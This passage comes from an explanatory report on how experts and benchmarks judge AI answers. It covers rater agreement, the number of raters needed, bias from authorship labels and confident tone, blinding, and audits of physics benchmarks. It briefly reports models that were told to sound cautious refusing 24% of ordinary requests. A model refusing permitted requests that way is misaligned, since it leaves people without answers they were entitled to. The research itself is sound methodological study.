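Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, studied an even broader judgement. They showed 16 people with at least a master's degree pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written for the same request. At least three people compared each of the 5,651 pairs and had to choose the better report overall. Two people judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Xu and colleagues' freelancers, who also chose between two answers,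 had broadly similar kappas.

### Whether agreement falls as judgements become more open

Sorted by their coefficients, the results suggest that agreement falls as judgements become more open:

| What the raters judged | Ratings per item | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers to engineering problems | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.97 |
| Intermediate quantities in the same responses | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.88 |
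| Individual steps in the same responses | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.78 |
| Correctness of one-word clinical answers | 10 | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.61 |
| Better of two research reports | 3 or more | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| Multiple-choice appraisal of cancer papers | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.34 |
| Difficulty of clinical questions | 10 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.21 |

The clinical answers do not fit this pattern well. They were only a word or a short term long, and the physicians had a reference answer, yet the physicians agreed less than the engineers did about the steps of a derivation. One reason may be that the researchers deliberately chose mostly questions for which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, which left many synonyms and vague terms to judge. The physicians also rated the answers without any discussion or practice round.

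Other differences between the studies make it risky to compare rows. The coefficients correct for chance in different ways and depend on how often raters use each category. Lv and colleagues filtered out weak reports before anyone compared them, which left closer, harder choices. But their annotators had to pass a test on 20 practice pairs, and the researchers reviewed batches with low agreement. The annotators were not necessarily specialists in the subject of a report.

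Comparisons within a study mostly support the pattern, and they are more trustworthy because the raters and much of the procedure stay the same. Engineers agreed more about final answers than about steps, and physicians agreed more about correctness than about difficulty. In the study of research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology, and 0.35 for the arts.

A clear rule can help raters agree even when a task is open-ended. Gull and colleagues asked three experts to classify each of 137 wrong answers as one of six types of error or "no error". Kappa was 0.91, although the task seems harder than judging whether a step is correct, because one wrong answer can contain several kinds of mistake. The experts had an ordered list that ran from hallucination to calculation error and had to choose the first type that applied, which settled many cases where they could reasonably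 have chosen differently.

For the Delft study, this suggests that raters would probably have agreed more on a Bachelor question with a numerical answer than on the likely impact of advice about an open research question. It is impossible to say how much more. The anchors for impact are so vague that their wording alone could have caused disagreement.

### What goes into a single score

A score reflects more than the quality of the answer. Suppose an engineer gives a chatbot's answer a 3 in a study where the average score is 3.5. With enough ratings, researchers could divide that score into parts:

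| Part | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Average of all scores in the study | 3.5 |
| Answer quality: most raters like this answer more than average | +0.5 |
| Severity: this engineer scores everything low | −0.6 |
| Interaction: this engineer dislikes the numerical method used here | −0.7 |
| Noise: the engineer would score it differently on another day | +0.3 |
| Score | 3.0 |

"Quality" here means only the average opinion of all suitable raters, which can still be wrong.

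If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores:

σ²(score) = σ²(quality) + σ²(severity) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(noise)

With only one rating per answer, researchers can't separate any of these parts. If several people score the same set of answers, each person's average shows how severe they are. To separate interaction from noise, researchers also need the same person to score the same answer twice, as Gull and colleagues' experts did.

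### How many raters an answer needs

Averaging several people's scores reduces the influence of severity, interaction and noise. The reliability of a single rating, R₁, is the share of the total variance that comes from answer quality. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over m raters:

Rₘ = mR₁ / (1 + (m − 1)R₁)

This is the same equation that linked alpha to the average correlation, with raters in place of criteria.

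Suppose scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from answer quality, 0.2 from severity and 0.4 from interaction and noise. R₁ is then 0.4. A single score would typically differ from the average rater's opinion by √0.6, or about 0.8 points, which is enough to turn "mostly correct" into "partly correct". With six raters, the typical error falls to √(0.6/6), or about 0.3 points, and the reliability rises to 2.4/3 = 0.8. If a new panel of six scored the same answers, its averages would correlate at about 0.8 with the original panel's.

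Solving the formula for m gives the number of raters for any target, rounded up:

| Reliability of one rating | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

For yes-or-no judgements, kappa can roughly substitute for R₁. At the physicians' kappa of 0.61, averaging three raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. At the kappa of 0.43 for research reports, reaching 0.8 would take six raters, and averaging three would give about 0.7.

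The number of raters needed also depends on the purpose. If every rater scores every answer and researchers only want to rank the answers, differences in severity don't matter, because a strict rater lowers all the scores equally. Leaving severity out raises R₁ in the example from 0.4 to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so four raters are enough instead of six. If researchers only want an average over hundreds of answers, as in the Delft study, one rater per answer can be a sensible choice because strict and generous scores partly cancel out, but a single score is a poor basis for saying which answers were good.

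### Letting raters share some answers

To get six ratings for each of the 594 Delft answers, each participant would have had to rate 18 answers rather than 3, and many people would have declined. Researchers can instead give only some of the answers to more than one rater.

Philipp and colleagues used such a design. They had all ten physicians grade 200 questions, to measure agreement across the panel, and added breadth by dividing another 3,600 among nine of the physicians so that two graded each question. Each of the nine therefore graded 1,000 questions in total. When two physicians could not settle the verdict on an answer to one of the additional questions, the tenth graded that answer too. This happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, and the extra rating produced a majority for 2,537 of them.

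In a study like Delft's, each participant could have graded one more answer, to a question from a colleague in the same field. This would have added a third to the work and given 198 answers a second rating. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.4, its margin of error would be about 0.12 in either direction, which is precise enough to distinguish poor agreement from good.

The colleague would not have written the question, though, so some of the difference between the two scores would come from the participant knowing what they had meant to ask. A third rating, by another colleague, would help to isolate this effect. Participants could also regrade an answer to one of their own questions a few weeks later. If their two scores differed as much as those of two colleagues, most of the disagreement between colleagues would be noise.

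Raters' severity is harder to compare across fields. A mathematician and a hydrologist can be compared only if they grade the same answer or are linked through other raters. For example, a physicist might grade one answer that the mathematician also graded and another that the hydrologist also graded. Without such a link, a low average for hydrology could mean that ChatGPT answered worse or that hydrologists are stricter.

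### Disagreement as error and as information

Reliability formulas treat disagreement between raters as error to be averaged out. This is appropriate when an answer contains a definite mistake, such as a wrong factor in a beam calculation. A rater who gives that answer a 5 for correctness has missed the mistake, and adding raters makes it more likely that someone will catch it. But on a question the field has not settled, a split between raters may be the study's most informative result.

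Agreement statistics do not distinguish between these cases. Lv and colleagues, for example, used annotators' majority votes to test a model that predicts which research report people prefer. The model's predictions matched the majority vote 65.7% of the time. The researchers describe the annotators' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit, but whether it is one depends on why the annotators disagreed.

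Suppose every pair has a report that most people prefer, and each annotator picks it 83% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on about 71% of pairs. But a model that always picked the report most people prefer would match the majority of three annotators 92% of the time, so there would be plenty of room for improvement.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 43% of the pairs and the rest are toss-ups. Two annotators would again agree on about 71% of pairs, but no model could match the majority more often than that. In either case, all three annotators would agree on 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% the researchers observed, so three votes per pair cannot show which explanation is right. Ten votes could, because individual slips would often produce splits of about eight to two, and toss-ups splits near five to five.

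Raters' reasons can be useful where their votes are not. In the cancer study, specialists often listed different limitations of the same paper without contradicting one another. A statistic that compares their lists treats this as disagreement, although the combined list is more complete than any single specialist's. The specialists directly contradicted each other on only 4 of the 336 multiple-choice items, where one said that a paper supported a criterion for the virus causing cancer and another said that the paper refuted it.

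On some other questions, which allowed several choices, one expert would call a paper's methods appropriate and another inappropriate. The researchers dropped these questions because they found them confusing. But the researchers also suggest that specialists from different fields may weigh a study's strengths differently, in which case the dropped answers reflected real disagreement about methods.

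To find out whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from differing scientific views, researchers can have raters score an answer independently, exchange written reasons and then score it again. An engineer who missed a factor in a beam formula will probably change the score once a colleague points it out. Two physicists with rival theories of superconductivity may read each other's reasons and keep their scores. Researchers should also keep the original scores, since a junior rater may give way to a professor without being persuaded.

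## What a score means without blinding or a comparison

ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.51 out of 5 for scientific correctness in the Delft study. That score is hard to judge because the participants graded nobody else's answers. With the same questions and raters, a third-year student might have scored lower and a professor from the same department higher, or the professor might have done worse than ChatGPT on questions outside their specialty. A search engine might have led to a better answer in less time. The participants also knew that ChatGPT had written every answer, which could have pushed the scores up or down.

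### What students, pass marks and rival systems add

A comparison group helps separate the quality of an answer from the severity of its rater. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, two experts scored plain-language versions of medical reports on a scale from 4 to 20. A sports scientist gave the AI-written versions 17.9 on average, and a geriatrician gave them 13.9. Both experts also scored versions written by people, without knowing which were which. The sports scientist gave these 16.8 and the geriatrician 14.5. The sports scientist therefore rated the AI versions 1.1 points higher than the human ones, while the geriatrician rated them 0.6 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance. The experts differed by 4.0 points on the AI versions' scores but by only 1.7 on how those versions compared with the human ones,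 because most of the 4.0-point difference came from how generously each expert scored.

A comparison group also helps account for the difficulty of the questions. ChatGPT's average for correctness at Delft fell from 3.76 on Bachelor questions to 3.35 on Master questions. If students had averaged 4.2 and 3.0 on the same questions, ChatGPT would have gone from behind them to ahead of them, even though its own scores fell. The right group depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer deciding whether to consult a chatbot should compare it with whatever they would otherwise use, which is more likely to be a handbook or a colleague than a student.

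A pass mark shows whether an answer meets an existing standard. But universities set pass marks for human students, assuming that a student who can answer a sample of questions can probably handle similar ones. This may not hold for a chatbot whose training data included some textbook problems thousands of times and others not at all.

Including a second system in a study helps readers choose between products. When superconductivity experts graded six systems blind, their scores showed which answers they preferred, but the highest-scoring system could still have been too unreliable to use.

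### Students and ChatGPT in 32 courses

In *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those of students at New York University Abu Dhabi. For each course, a lecturer supplied ten questions and three randomly chosen student answers to each. In January 2023 the researchers pasted every question into ChatGPT word for word and collected three answers to each. They then shuffled the six answers to each question and labelled them "Submission 1" to "Submission 6".

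Three graders per course scored all the submissions using a rubric and model solutions, producing 5,760 grades for 1,920 answers. The graders were assistants, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students, or senior students who had earned an A in the course. The researchers told the lecturers not to reveal that a machine had written some of the answers.

Reliability between graders was above 0.6 in 26 courses. Four of the other six were essay-based, where one would expect more disagreement. The remaining two were human-centred data science and object-oriented programming.

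ChatGPT's grades matched or exceeded the students' in nine courses, including data structures, civil engineering materials, biopsychology and public policy. (The paper's discussion gives the number as twelve, but its results section lists nine.) "Matched" apparently means that ChatGPT's average was not significantly lower. With only 30 answers on each side, the test could miss a moderate gap in the students' favor. In one of the nine courses, object-oriented programming, the graders did not agree well.

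The comparison with students makes individual scores easier to interpret. For example, ChatGPT's average grade on questions that called for creativity was 7.5, while the students' was 7.9. ChatGPT beat the students only on questions that required factual knowledge, and fell furthest behind on mathematics. The gap was much smaller on questions that demanded the highest levels of knowledge and thinking than on intermediate ones. This may be because students also find the most demanding questions hard, or because graders have less to check in the answers, but it is impossible to tell from the grades.

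The student group may not have been typical, because students had to consent to the use of their work and those who had done badly may have been less willing. The lecturers also reviewed the grades and could have recognised the student answers, which they had supplied. Still, researchers can use this design to answer a question that they could not answer with the Delft study's. The result is only of historical interest by the standards of late 2026.

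### Ten engineering subjects and a pass mark

In *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's results with pass marks. In early 2023, nine academics gave the free version of ChatGPT all the assessment tasks from ten subjects at seven Australian universities, then marked the answers themselves, knowing that ChatGPT had produced them. To limit the resulting bias, they gave a numerical mark only where a question had a definite answer, and otherwise recorded a pass or a fail. A marker who knows the source can still be biased about whether an essay passes, but there is less room for bias than with a numerical mark.

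The researchers reported overall marks for four subjects:

| Subject | Overall mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming | 68.2% | Comfortable pass |
| Mathematics | 58% | Pass |
| Engineering physics | 56.9% | Pass |
| Manufacturing technology | 47% | Narrow fail |

The four marks average 57.5%, which looks like a pass even though ChatGPT failed manufacturing. In the other six subjects, which relied more on laboratory work, projects and research, the academics thought a student would be unlikely to pass on ChatGPT's work alone. One recurring problem was made-up references.

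Even a pass could conceal many wrong answers. In mathematics, ChatGPT often got the final answer wrong but collected partial marks for its method. One question asked for the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The rows of the matrix were (1, 1, 2), (0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 3). Every entry below the diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues λ satisfy

(1 − λ)(2 − λ)(3 − λ) = 0

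and are simply 1, 2 and 3. ChatGPT described the method correctly, slipped in the algebra and found only one eigenvalue. On other attempts it found two or three, and it got the eigenvectors (the directions themselves) wrong every time. Markers reward a correct method because a student who knows it can usually get the right answer with more care. An engineer who needs the number cannot use the answer at all.

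The marks are also close to a best case. If an answer failed, the academics reworded the prompt and tried again until it passed or they concluded that it never would. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Delft participants, by contrast, graded only the first answer. A student working at home could also make three attempts, but would have to know which answer to hand in. Nikolic and colleagues acknowledge that their experience of marking helped them improve the prompts.

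Neal and Grundy, two of the researchers, later summarised the work for chemical engineers in *Making the Grade*. They write that ChatGPT "performed extremely well and often scored full marks" on closed tasks, including numerical ones. But the marks for mathematics and physics, which come largely from such tasks, suggest that it did less well.

The team repeated the tests in early 2024 on the same ten subjects, adding newer systems. In online quizzes, ChatGPT-3.5 still mostly scored between 50 and 70%, while GPT-4 often reached 80 to 85%. Readers could attribute most of this gain to the newer model because the subjects and procedure were the same. Comparing the Delft average with a rating from a different university a year later would not justify that conclusion.

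### What happens when raters know the source

Researchers can test whether raters treat a machine's work differently by showing people the same texts with different labels. If they assign the labels at random, any systematic difference in the scores comes from the label.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes such an experiment with written advice and 500 participants. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) examined how people judge fallacious reasoning, and *Know Your Author* (2026) used short stories. All three found higher average scores for texts with a human label, but the differences varied greatly:

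| Experiment | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* | 3.91 | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| *Label Over Logic?* | 3.90 | 3.14 | About 0.9 |
| *Know Your Author* | 4.72 | 4.52 | About 0.14 (not significant) |

The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the scores to make the rows easier to compare. The large effect in the second row is for the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label. Those who had forgotten it were presumably less affected.

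The experiment with short stories had about 85 readers per label, so the difference of 0.20 has a margin of error of roughly 0.43. The data are compatible with a penalty of 0.6 points for AI or a small advantage, so they do not show that the label had no effect.

In the advice experiment, participants rated AI-written texts 4.05 and human-written texts 3.46, whatever the label said. This gap of 0.59 is nearly twice the effect of the label, so a biased panel could still have picked the better texts.

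Two of the experiments also included unlabelled texts, which scored lowest of all. They averaged 3.02 in *Label Over Logic?* and 4.37 in *Know Your Author*, although neither average was significantly below the one for texts labelled as AI. The apparent penalty for AI-labelled texts may therefore come partly from raters giving higher scores to texts labelled as human. Telling raters that ChatGPT wrote an answer may change its score very little, but the comparison would still be unfair if they also graded an answer they knew a professor had written.

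Labels that say who wrote a text can bias LLM judges as well as human raters. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators chose between human and AI passages that imitated a literary style. Swapping the labels raised the share who chose the AI passage by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 points among AI models. For fallacies, *Label Over Logic?* found that labels swayed people more than models. Researchers should therefore hide the source from LLM judges too.

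None of these experiments had specialists grade technical answers in their own field. The closest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), in which 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper. Experts had written half of the answers, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 had written the other half. The clinicians were not told which were which, and they guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance.

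The clinicians' scores nevertheless closely followed their guesses about who had written each answer. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for those they attributed to AI. The gap was wider for emotional empathy, at 4.12 compared with 2.42. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts.

But the clinicians chose these labels themselves, so their opinion of an answer could have influenced the label, rather than the reverse. A psychologist who finds an answer cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. *Beauty Is Human: When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It* (2026) describes this pattern in art. One of its analyses uses data from 230 people who rated poems before saying whether they thought a human or an AI had written them, so the question about the source could not influence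 the rating.

A comparison with the advice experiment suggests that this explains much of the clinicians' pattern. In that experiment, randomly assigned labels changed emotional empathy scores by 0.33 points. Among the clinicians, who made their own guesses, the gap was 1.70 points, about five times as large. The ratio is only rough because the texts and raters differed, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole 1.70 points as prejudice against machines.

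### Whether the Delft raters were biased

If the Delft participants marked ChatGPT's answers down by 0.31 points, as raters did in the advice experiment, the same answers would have averaged about 3.8 for correctness under a human name. But the participants may also have been too generous. In early 2023 many people were astonished that a chatbot could answer a technical question at all, and a professor may have graded the answers against what they expected from a machine.

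Schulze Balhorn and colleagues classified 81% of the participants' comments as neutral in tone. This makes open hostility or enthusiasm unlikely, but bias can affect a score without affecting the tone of a comment. A participant might write "lacks detail" about a chatbot's answer and give it a 3 for completeness, then write the same about a colleague's answer and give it a 4. At least 239 of the 594 answers received no comment. Positive and negative comments were equally common, but sceptics and enthusiasts could still have biased individual scores in opposite directions, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

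A bias that was the same for every question would not change the study's trends. If every score were 0.3 too low, the gap between Bachelor and Master questions would still be 0.41. The bias would distort the trends only if it varied with the kind of question. It could plausibly be strongest for open research questions, because when raters have little to check, their general opinion of chatbots can influence the score more.

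The Delft researchers could have measured the bias by telling a random half of the participants that the answers came from a person. If participants' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the difference between two groups of 99 would have a margin of error of about 0.22 points, which gives a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. But this would have meant deceiving half of the participants. It would have been more honest to add answers by colleagues and leave all the answers unlabelled.

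### Confident wording

Raters who don't know who wrote an answer can still see its style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses' quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the language was.

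The researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious responses were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

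Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68, but better responses may also sound more confident, so this does not prove that assertiveness raised the score. The hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. When the researchers asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model with the cautious instruction explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious models also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction, and the researchers left refusals out of the main analysis. The researchers' own checks are not a neutral standard, because they knew what the experiment was about.

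Another part of the study shows a halo effect directly. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch doesn't change whether the response's statements are true, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts independently of the request. The workers still marked these responses as less factual, apparently because they had decided the responses were bad and then found errors to match.

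Experts know more facts, so a confident tone should mislead them less often. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with specialists grading answers in their own field, so the size of the difference is unknown. Experts may not be immune, though. The freelance experts who compared long answers for Xu and colleagues cited ease of reading as often as crowdworkers did. An expert who is short of time may also check only the passages that sound doubtful and miss confident mistakes.

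Length can have a similar effect. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer of about 290 words above a human answer of 55 words on accuracy, terminology and comprehensiveness. The median score for comprehensiveness was 5 for the AI and 2 for the human, as one would expect with five times as much text. The AI answer may also have been more accurate, but a longer answer can seem more accurate just because it looks thorough. The physiotherapists agreed well with one another, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length, because all three saw the same difference.

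Researchers could test engineers with the beam answer from the first section. They could write four versions, combining either the correct factor of 3 or the wrong factor of 8 with either a confident or a hesitant tone. Each engineer would grade one version. If engineers missed the wrong factor more often when the tone was confident, the tone would be responsible, because the formula, working and length would be the same.

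### When raters recognise the machine

Blinding works only if raters cannot tell who wrote each answer. Chatbots often use bullet points, paragraphs of similar length and a closing summary, and a lecturer who has read a few hundred such answers will start to recognize the style. The Abu Dhabi graders had six answers to each question, three of them from the same chatbot. The researchers accepted any change of wording as a new answer, so two of those three could be nearly identical. Most graders today would suspect that a chatbot wrote them, though few would have in January 2023.

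A simple model shows how much bias remains. Suppose raters take off L points whenever they believe that a machine wrote an answer, and guess the source correctly with probability q. On average, AI answers then lose qL points and human answers lose (1 − q)L, because raters mistake some of those for machine work. The remaining bias against AI is

qL − (1 − q)L = (2q − 1)L

With L at 0.31 points, the bias is 0 if raters guess at random, 0.19 if they are right 80% of the time, and 0.31 if they are always right. Researchers can estimate q by asking raters at the end of the study to guess which answers came from a machine. Asking earlier may encourage raters to look for signs of a machine while they grade.

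Franke Föyen and colleagues kept q near one half partly by editing bullet points and other typical signs out of the chatbot's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used paraphrasing software to disguise ChatGPT's answers from two AI-writing detectors. Before paraphrasing, the detectors mistook 49% and 32% of the answers for human work. The researchers then ran the answers through every mode of Quillbot, with its synonym setting at the maximum. At least one paraphrased version fooled the first detector for 98% of the answers and the second for 95%. These figures are for software, and a human grader may notice other signs.

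Rewriting every answer in a common style, including those by people, would make the source harder to guess. It could also remove differences in length, layout and confidence, so that raters would compare mainly the content. But paraphrasing can introduce or remove technical errors. In engineering, stress is force per unit area and strain is relative deformation, so a tool that treats the two words as synonyms can make a true sentence false. A language model that rewrites the beam answer might correct the 8 to a 3 without flagging the change, and the rater would then be grading the correction instead of the original answer.

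Rewriting also removes information that users need. A warning such as "check this value before you build" is part of both the tone and the advice. Cutting a 290-word answer to 55 words would discard some of the detail that made it useful. A study of how well a product serves engineers should show raters the product's original answers.

Researchers can use both the original and the rewritten answers, with a different group of experts grading each version and another specialist checking that the editing did not change the technical content. If a chatbot leads the human authors by 0.6 points on the original answers and by 0.2 on the rewritten ones, about two thirds of its lead came from presentation.

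## Expert ratings compared with automatic benchmarks

Automatic benchmarks avoid several biases that affect human raters. A program that compares a chatbot's answer with a stored one isn't biased for or against chatbots, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. Automatic benchmarks are also cheap to run. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) put 50 research-level physics problems to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for $116, whereas a world expert might need up to a day for one of them. Every model gets the same questions under the same rules, so a difference between two scores should come from the models.

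Experts can judge an answer even when there is no stored answer to compare it with, such as a plan for an experiment. They can also notice that a question makes no sense or that the stored answer is wrong. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of physicists published tests of how much these abilities matter.

### An audit of six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists who used them at work reported that they were very capable. The researchers, most of them at Yale University, had specialists check the questions, stored answers and grading of six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, which are the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark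 (on the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and CritPt. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists created CritPt, and its problems resemble entry-level research projects.

On four of the benchmarks, the researchers looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed every attempt according to the original grader. It had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the other two. This left 250 of 502 questions. Physics doctoral students read each question, the stored answer, one of the model's responses and a preliminary review written by an AI system. They then assigned one of three labels:

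- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the stored answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and stored answer are sound and the model is right, but the grader rejected its answer.
- **Model error:** the question and stored answer are sound, and the model is wrong.

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
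| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, 148 of 152 rejections were not the model's fault. The model may still have made mistakes in some of the 57 cases labeled as benchmark errors, because that label takes precedence over the others.

The grader errors are easier to interpret. One PHYBench question is about three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball weighs P. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the stored answer was √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 shows, but the grading program gave the model 0.

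This derivation confirms both expressions. The centres of the balls form a regular tetrahedron, so each contact force N on the top ball is at an angle θ to the vertical, where cos θ = √(2/3) and sin θ = 1/√3. Three such forces support the weight, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The top ball therefore pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of N/√3 = P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope leaving each lower ball pull it inwards with a force of √3T. Balancing these forces gives T = P/(3√6), or about 0.136P.

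PHYBench's scoring program uses an edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one expression into another, so it can mark down a correct answer for how it is written. PRISM-Physics also scores by fixed rules, and its program rejected a four-part answer about an Olympic diver that a reviewer called "identical" to the reference answer.

Other questions left out information needed to answer them. One in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance or speed. The model replied that the information was insufficient, while the stored answer was 33 nanoseconds. A CritPt challenge asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist reading either question would have asked for the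 missing information.

Experts can also find out why a model fails. After the corrections, there were 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right in at most one of four attempts. In one, it had to add three numbers that describe the symmetry of certain diagrams. It found the correct numbers (48, 16 and 128) all four times, but added their reciprocals instead. In another, it calculated where the fragments of an exploding projectile would land using a centre-of-mass rule that does not work if they land at different times. A benchmark scores both as 0, although the model misread the first question and misapplied physics in the second.

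### Where the higher scores came from

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly, and fixed the flawed ones where they could. They found flaws in 30 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 questions and in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they had the expertise to review. On the other four benchmarks, the researchers dropped the flawed questions. They then tested the model again and used a language model to compare its answers with the stored answers.

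The last column of this table multiplies each score by the number of questions, which gives the average number the model got right in one attempt:

| Benchmark | Questions | Score of GPT-5.6-Sol | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
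| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

The increases have different causes. On PRISM-Physics, the model got credit for 57 more questions, mainly because the new grader recognised correct answers. On HLE-Physics, it got credit for slightly fewer questions, and its score rose only because the total had 86 fewer questions.

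The published score of 78.7% is a fair description of the model's performance on the 116 remaining questions, but a rough guide to how it would have done on the original 202. Dropping a question that has no valid answer is reasonable, but a repaired version might have been difficult. If specialists had repaired all 86 dropped questions and the model had solved half of them, its score on the full set would have been about 66%. The score would have been 45% if it had solved none of them and 88% if it had solved them all.

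The jump on CritPt is harder to trace. Its official answers are secret, so the specialists solved the challenges themselves and graded against their own answers. Even before they repaired anything, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed. The choice of challenges can explain little of the increase from the official 32.3%. That score corresponds to about 22.6 successes in 70 challenges, and even if all of these had been among the 56, the official score on them would have been only 40.4%. The rest of the increase must come from differences in how the two teams ran the model and graded its answers. Ansari and colleagues suspect the official grading, but nobody can confirm this without seeing the official key and verdicts.

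They also cite a separate audit by Anthropic, in which experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. This is further evidence that the original scores were much too low, though it does not confirm the 87.5% because the model and the corrections were different.

The audit also casts doubt on the claim that benchmarks compare models fairly. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the corrections, both scored about 90%. Nearly all the dropped or regraded answers had been failures of GPT-5.6-Sol, so the corrections may have favoured it slightly, but the original 20-point gap clearly didn't reflect a difference in physics ability. A program that applies the same rule to every model can still penalise one more than another for how it writes formulas.

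### What the audit could have missed

On four benchmarks, the researchers checked only rejected answers, so they could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. A grader can accept a wrong answer when the model guesses on a multiple-choice question or repeats a mistake in the stored solution. The grader accepted the model's answer on 252 questions. If 5% of these answers were wrong, that would add about 13 model errors to the 12 that the audit found.

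Some of the accepted questions are probably flawed too. On the two benchmarks where specialists selected questions regardless of whether the model had failed them, 60% and 38% of those questions had flaws. A model can pass a flawed question by using the convention the question's author had in mind, and such questions stayed in the corrected sets of the other four benchmarks.

The reviewers' labels were not fully reliable either. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on the label for 140 (71%). In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or stored answer and the other blamed the grader. In the other 22, exactly one reviewer blamed the model. The final count of model errors was 12, so the reviewers can have agreed that the model was at fault at most 12 times. When one reviewer blamed the model, the other therefore usually did not.

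This uncertainty does not overturn the main result. If a third reviewer had settled all 22 of these disputes against the model, at most 34 of the 250 rejections would have been model errors. A more serious concern is that the reviewers saw an AI-written review before they chose a label. If that review tended to be biased in the model's favor, both reviewers could have agreed on the same wrong label.

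In a more balanced audit, specialists would review a random sample of accepted and rejected answers without seeing the original verdicts. They would first solve each problem without AI help. This would be slower, but it could lower a score as well as raise it.

### Fifty new problems with numerical answers

Chandra and colleagues collected new problems instead of repairing old ones. They asked specialists for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their own papers. One problem requires adapting a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The researchers kept problems that AI systems could solve, avoiding the bias that comes from selecting a model's failures.

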